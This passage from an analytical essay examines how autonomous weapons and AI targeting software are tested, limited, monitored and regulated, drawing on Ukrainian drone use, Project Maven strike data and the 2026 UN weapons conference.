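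Testers cannot sample the enemy's future choices, whatever their budget. Next year's camouflage does not exist yet, and the enemy may choose it after watching how the weapon behaves. An independent team that plays the enemy may find real weaknesses, but if it finds none, the result covers only the tactics that team could think of in the time it had. The total variation limit does not help either, because the enemy's choice determines the distance it depends on.

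Some claims about a weapon can be established without a sample of the enemy's future behaviour, because they rest on physical limits. A drone with enough battery for 30 kilometres can't reach a town 100 kilometres away, however the enemy repaints its tanks, and a drone with one warhead can't make two explosive attacks.

The argument that testing is incomplete and enemies adapt also applies to artillery shells and soldiers, which armies already accept. It counts specifically against autonomous weapons only if the errors that testing missed will be more frequent, more harmful or harder to stop in those weapons. Scharre's concern that many copies could share one flaw gives some support to this claim, since a thousand soldiers are unlikely to misread a strange vehicle in exactly the same way, and those who are unsure can ask.

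### Bounded risk, retraining and narrow uses

Defenders of these weapons can argue that an army needs a limit on the risk, not a complete test. This is a correct standard, and engineers apply it to bridges and aircraft, but its usefulness depends on how the limit is set. If an army releases 50 drones with one warhead each, they can cause at most 50 wrong explosions, even if the classifier fails every time. That limit holds whatever camouflage the enemy uses, but few commanders would find it low enough. To set a limit of one or two, the army must rely on the classifier's error rate in tests, which can change when battlefield conditions differ from test conditions.

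A second reply is that combat supplies data for quick retraining. Good evidence shows that feedback from the front improves weapons. A Ukrainian sergeant told DW that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, did poorly at first but hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk after the company responded to complaints. The American V-BAT reconnaissance drone passed Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Adapting to a new sound can be much faster. CSIS reports that Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, and then updates all its stations remotely.

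Whether retraining keeps up depends on the enemy's speed as well. Suppose recognition falls from 90 to 70 per cent each time the enemy changes its camouflage, which it does every 30 days, and retraining restores it to 90. If retraining and retesting take 10 days, the average over the month is

(10 × 70 + 20 × 90) ÷ 30 ≈ 83 per cent

If they take 30 days, the software is always one change behind and the average stays at 70. Shortening the retest improves these figures but leaves less time to find out what the update made worse.

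Zvook is also an easier case than an attack drone. Its stations stay in place and keep recording, and a mistaken alert can lead to a radar check. A drone that explodes on its target sends back no recording of its own unless it has a working link, as the reported test near Bakhmut showed. The data that do come back are uneven, because crews notice when tanks escape and send in the footage, but nobody may report that a drone struck a farm vehicle behind enemy lines. Retraining on such data can reduce missed targets without reducing wrong attacks.

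The third reply is that some uses change less than others. A weapon that defends a ship against missiles over open water does not encounter tractors, schools or returning residents, so its trials may stay relevant for years. This is probably the strongest of the three replies, but conditions can change even for a narrow task. Aircraft parked at an air base are a narrow class of target in a known place, yet Russia changed how they looked. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had been prepared mainly for ballistic missiles, but they had to operate with many friendly jets overhead.

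The best guide to how long a test result will stay valid is how hard it would be for the enemy to change the feature the weapon relies on. A tank crew can change its vehicle's colour in an afternoon. A ballistic missile has to travel fast along a high arc to reach a distant target, and slowing it down to confuse the defence would make it much less useful to the enemy. An assessor can therefore give old trials more weight when the weapon recognises targets by speed and trajectory rather than by appearance, provided that the other traffic in the area has stayed the same.

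## Deciding on limits before release and monitoring after it

Trials never measure all of a weapon's errors, but the assessor still has to decide how the army may use it. The assessor can refuse release, require a person to approve each target, or let the weapon choose targets within set limits.

| Choice | Error it reduces | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse release | All of this weapon's errors | The targets it would have hit | The army uses something worse instead |
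| A person approves each target | False alarms that a person can recognise | Operators, time and a working link | The enemy jams the link, or the person approves without checking |
| Small area | Wrong attacks on passing traffic | Targets outside the area | The weapon misjudges its own position |
| Short duration | Attacks under outdated instructions | Targets that arrive late | The drone comes down with a live warhead when its time runs out |
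| Few target types | Confusion between similar objects | Most infantry and light vehicles | The classifier gives a bus a permitted label |
| Good weather only | Sensor errors | Days of fog, rain or snow | The weather changes in flight |
| Few attacks | Total harm from any error | Military effect | One warhead can still kill many people |

Refusing to allow an autonomous weapon protects civilians only if whatever replaces it is safer for them. An army that is forbidden to send an autonomous drone against a gun may shell the gun's position instead, so the assessor should compare the civilian harm expected from the drone with that expected from the shelling. A refusal can also be temporary, for example until the developer has tested the weapon in snow.

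### When the link to the operator fails

Suppose an operator rejects nine in ten false alarms, and jamming breaks the link in 40 per cent of cases. If the weapon attacks without approval whenever the link is down, the share of false alarms that become attacks is

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46

or 46 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the link always worked. If the weapon holds fire instead, the share falls to 6 per cent, but it also loses at least 40 per cent of its real targets. A unit under heavy jamming will be tempted to change this setting, so the assessor should find out who can change it and whether the drone records the change.

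Approval can also fail while the link works, because supervisors may trust the software too much or have too little time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the lack of time at a hearing in Washington in September. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and a person needs three minutes to check each, that person can check only 20. The other 40 have to wait, or someone approves them unchecked. A rule that requires approval therefore also needs to limit the number of proposals per hour.

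### Limits on area, time, targets, weather and numbers

Limits on area and time reduce the number of civilians a weapon meets. Suppose three civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre, and the weapon wrongly attacks 1 per cent of those it meets. If it searches 10 square kilometres for two hours, it meets about 60, and the chance of a wrong attack is

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45

If the weapon searches 2 square kilometres for half an hour, it encounters about three, and the chance falls to 3 per cent with the same classifier. But the crew has to know much more precisely where and when the target will appear.

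Position errors matter more in small areas. If a drone's estimate of its own position can be 50 metres off, it has to stay 50 metres inside the boundary. This margin removes about 14 per cent of a square covering 2 square kilometres, but 56 per cent of a square with sides of 300 metres.

An area limit can also keep software in the conditions it was trained for. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS explains in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that Ukrainian developers often retrain models for one sector of the front and one type of drone. Fighting differs along the front, and a high-flying reconnaissance drone films vehicles from a different angle than a low-flying attack drone. Good results in one sector are therefore weak grounds for releasing the software in another.

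A list of permitted target types can't stop an attack on an ambulance that the classifier has labelled "tank". The list gives better protection when the permitted targets look unlike anything civilian, which is true of warships but not of trucks. If the list excludes people, the software doesn't have to identify human figures as combatants, but an attack on a truck can still kill its driver.

A weather rule has to apply during the flight as well as at launch. The drone that strayed for 20 minutes over western Ukraine took off before the rain began, so a rule that applied only at launch would not have stopped it.

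An army can limit wrong attacks without buying fewer drones by launching them in batches and inspecting the results of each batch before launching the next. Suppose the enemy repaints its vehicles and the share of wrong attacks jumps to 20 per cent. If the army launches 200 drones at once and each attacks something, about 40 attacks will be wrong. If it launches ten at a time and stops when an inspection finds a wrong attack, it will make about two wrong attacks on average if the inspections find every one, and about three if they find only half. Launching in batches takes longer, and inspection is hardest behind enemy lines, where armies most want to send such weapons.

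### Hitting a target and choosing one

Supporters of autonomous weapons often reply that people make mistakes too, and that software may make fewer. According to Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, automating one part of the task, navigation, raised the share of successful engagements from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. One or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine.

In these drones, a person chooses the target and the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Breaking Defense lists jamming, fatigue, fear and poor training as problems that can spoil a piloted attack. Software that takes over near the target removes much of this, so a large improvement is believable, though only in how the drone is steered.

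Suppose crews choose 100 vehicles to attack, including five civilian cars mistaken for military vehicles. At a 15 per cent success rate, the drones hit about 14 military vehicles and, on average, 0.75 civilian cars. At 75 per cent, they hit about 71 military vehicles and 3.75 civilian cars. Wrong hits are still 5 per cent of the total, but there are five times as many. If the army stopped after destroying as many military vehicles as before, it would hit no more civilian cars, but it will probably attack more because its drones are so much more effective. Better steering does prevent some harm, because a piloted drone that loses its signal may crash somewhere nobody intended.

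To judge a fully autonomous weapon, an assessor also needs to know what percentage of the objects it chose were lawful targets. The assessor can't get this from the CSIS figures, because the drones they describe did not choose their own targets.

Software can also outperform people at finding objects and still contribute to a wrong attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Human observers missed a vehicle driving through the Syrian village of Barisha, but Project Maven's software detected it, and the ground commander called in the attack. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results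 of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was in it.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven reportedly arrived at an airbase there. As The War Horse explains, Airwars compiles its records from official statements, Somali news reports, photographs, videos and social media. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

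| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose to 3.2 times their earlier level and strikes to 2.4 times, so deaths per strike rose to 1.3 times, and most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The rise in the last row, from about 9 strikes out of 64 to at least 31 out of 153, is weak evidence of a real change, because chance alone would produce a gap of that size about a quarter of the time.

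Software meant to find targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes, but changes to the rules for strikes could explain the whole increase without Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

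To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

The headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is accurate about the order of events, and the article acknowledges the other factors. It mainly argues that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. A Palantir spokesperson called the technology critical to protecting civilians in war, but supporting that claim would require the same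 comparison, which is missing. The results also apply only indirectly to autonomous weapons, since people approved the strikes in Somalia.

### A human mistake in Afghanistan

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

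Three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. Exhausted soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see an enemy in any movement. Similarly, a classifier can repeat a mistake in successive images that share the same misleading view.

Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to decide in close ground combat, because software matches patterns and cannot judge intent or context. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to confuse with a target.

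Ramos had good information and experienced men and still got it wrong, so his experience is a better argument for giving soldiers such software than for leaving the decision to them. A single case can't establish how often soldiers make such mistakes, and an assessor would need that rate to compare them with a machine. But the case does show one advantage people have over a drone without a link, since Ramos learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call and immediately told his commander that he was responsible.

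A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same recorded scenes and the same time to decide, and would count misses and false alarms separately. It would also let the soldiers do what they would do in the field, such as wait or ask another unit. The software should be compared with whatever the army would otherwise use, which may be a tired drone pilot with a poor video signal.

### What to record and when to withdraw

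After releasing a weapon, an army needs records to check whether the limits still suit the conditions. The records should cover every attack, including those the weapon broke off, and include the last images, the labels and scores, the estimated position, the software version, and whether a person approved the target. If the US military had kept similar records of what its targeting software proposed before each strike, it could have told Airwars which strikes used AI.

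Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than wrong attacks. If a weapon starts to attack a bus and cancels at 200 metres, nobody is hurt, but the same error has occurred in the early stages as in a fatal strike. Suppose the weapon cancels 19 out of 20 such attacks and completes one wrong attack in every 1,000 flights. After 100 flights, the crew will probably have seen no wrong attack but about two near misses. They will report near misses only if reporting doesn't get them into trouble, which was part of the difficulty with the Mark 14 torpedo.

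Before the weapon's release, while nobody depends on it, the army should set the conditions for withdrawing it. Suppose the trials supported the claim that at most 1 per cent of its attacks hit the wrong object, and observers check the next 100 attacks. The table compares two possible rules for withdrawal.

| Withdraw after | Chance of withdrawal if the rate is still 1% | Chance of withdrawal if it has risen to 5% |
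|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong attacks | 8% | 88% |
| 4 wrong attacks | 2% | 74% |

Under either rule, several attacks go wrong before anyone acts. Earlier warnings include a jump in cancelled attacks, falling confidence scores, new camouflage, and residents returning to the area. For some events, such as an attack outside the permitted area, a single occurrence should be enough to suspend use at once, because the safeguards should have made it almost impossible.

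If weapons already in the air have no communication link, an order to withdraw stops only those still on the ground, and the danger lasts until the airborne weapons reach their time limit. Somebody outside the unit should be able to give the order, since losing the weapon puts the unit at a military disadvantage. The order can be limited to the conditions in which the weapon failed, such as snow.

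Before the weapon returns to use, the developer should reproduce the failure, correct it and retest the software as it would after any other update. Even then, the first launches should be in small batches. New trials should also take place each year before the first snow and again when the leaves return, whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

### Why the record leaves out wrong attacks

A drone destroys its recordings when it explodes, but one that finds no target may return with them intact. If all the data comes from returning drones, it will include many correct decisions to hold fire and no completed attacks.

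Crews also look for results where they expect the enemy to be. Suppose 1,000 attacks hit 900 correct targets and 100 wrong ones. If crews see the outcome of 60 per cent of the attacks on correct targets but only 10 per cent of those on wrong targets, they record 540 correct attacks and 10 wrong ones. The apparent rate of wrong attacks is 1.8 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent. Watching more attacks in the same places would not correct this error.

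A better method is to choose attacks at random before launch and send a second drone to observe each one. A random sample of 100 would contain about ten wrong attacks, and the true rate estimated from ten would be between 5 and 18 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, but it isn't misleading as long as observers don't skip the dangerous or distant flights.

Even when people investigate, the first record may be wrong. On 1 April 2018, an American strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child. US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and acknowledged the two deaths a year later, according to The Intercept (2019). In early 2020, the command still counted these as the only civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes in the country. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the whole campaign killed between 91 and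 167 civilians.

Reports from residents and hospitals can fill some of these gaps, but outside monitors can struggle to tell whose strike caused the harm. Airwars found this harder as more countries operated in Somalia, and in 2024 it added a category for unknown international forces. In 2025, Africa Command also stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

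A legal duty to report civilian casualties can help with monitoring. In a 2026 report required by Congress, the United States accepted that two of its strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). But Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, writes that the military has still not accounted for dozens of other victims from 2025.

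### Bans, binding limits and national review

Some governments and campaigners want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), call such targeting a "moral red line" in a joint appeal for prohibitions and restrictions (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On this view, handing the decision to a machine is wrong even if the machine rarely errs, so no test result could settle whether these weapons should be allowed.

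A practical argument for the ban is that a picture of a person often can't show whether that person is a lawful target. One argument against it is that infantry are among the main dangers at the front, and an army that gives up these weapons may fear an enemy that keeps them. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, since the same drone could target trucks or people depending on its software.

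Binding limits on use would permit some autonomous weapons but restrict where, when and against what they may operate. These limits closely match those an assessor can set, and would also apply to states whose own reviewers are weak. Agreeing on the numbers would be difficult, because a 24-hour search may be reasonable over open sea but reckless near a town. A single limit for both would be either very strict or too loose to help.

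The remaining position is that states should apply existing law through their own testing and review. National reviewers can examine secret software and change a limit within days, which treaty negotiators can't do. But a government at war is judging a weapon it badly wants, and outsiders may never see the evidence. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) write in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that US senators are taking steps to regulate military AI, but important gaps remain in protecting civilians.

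The three positions are partly compatible. A state that accepted a ban on targeting people and limits on everything else would still need national tests to check whether a particular weapon complied.

### What the UN conference decided

The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended their review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Such decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

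The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a stronger proposal from October, which would have started treaty negotiations and required a draft protocol by 2028.

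Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have to produce a text by a set date, but any state that objects to binding rules can still block them at the end.

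Even a binding protocol might leave out much of the technology involved in recent mistakes. The Intercept, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, points out that the definition used at the UN covers only systems that both select and strike targets. Maven finds targets for people and other weapons to attack, so it would fall outside the rules.
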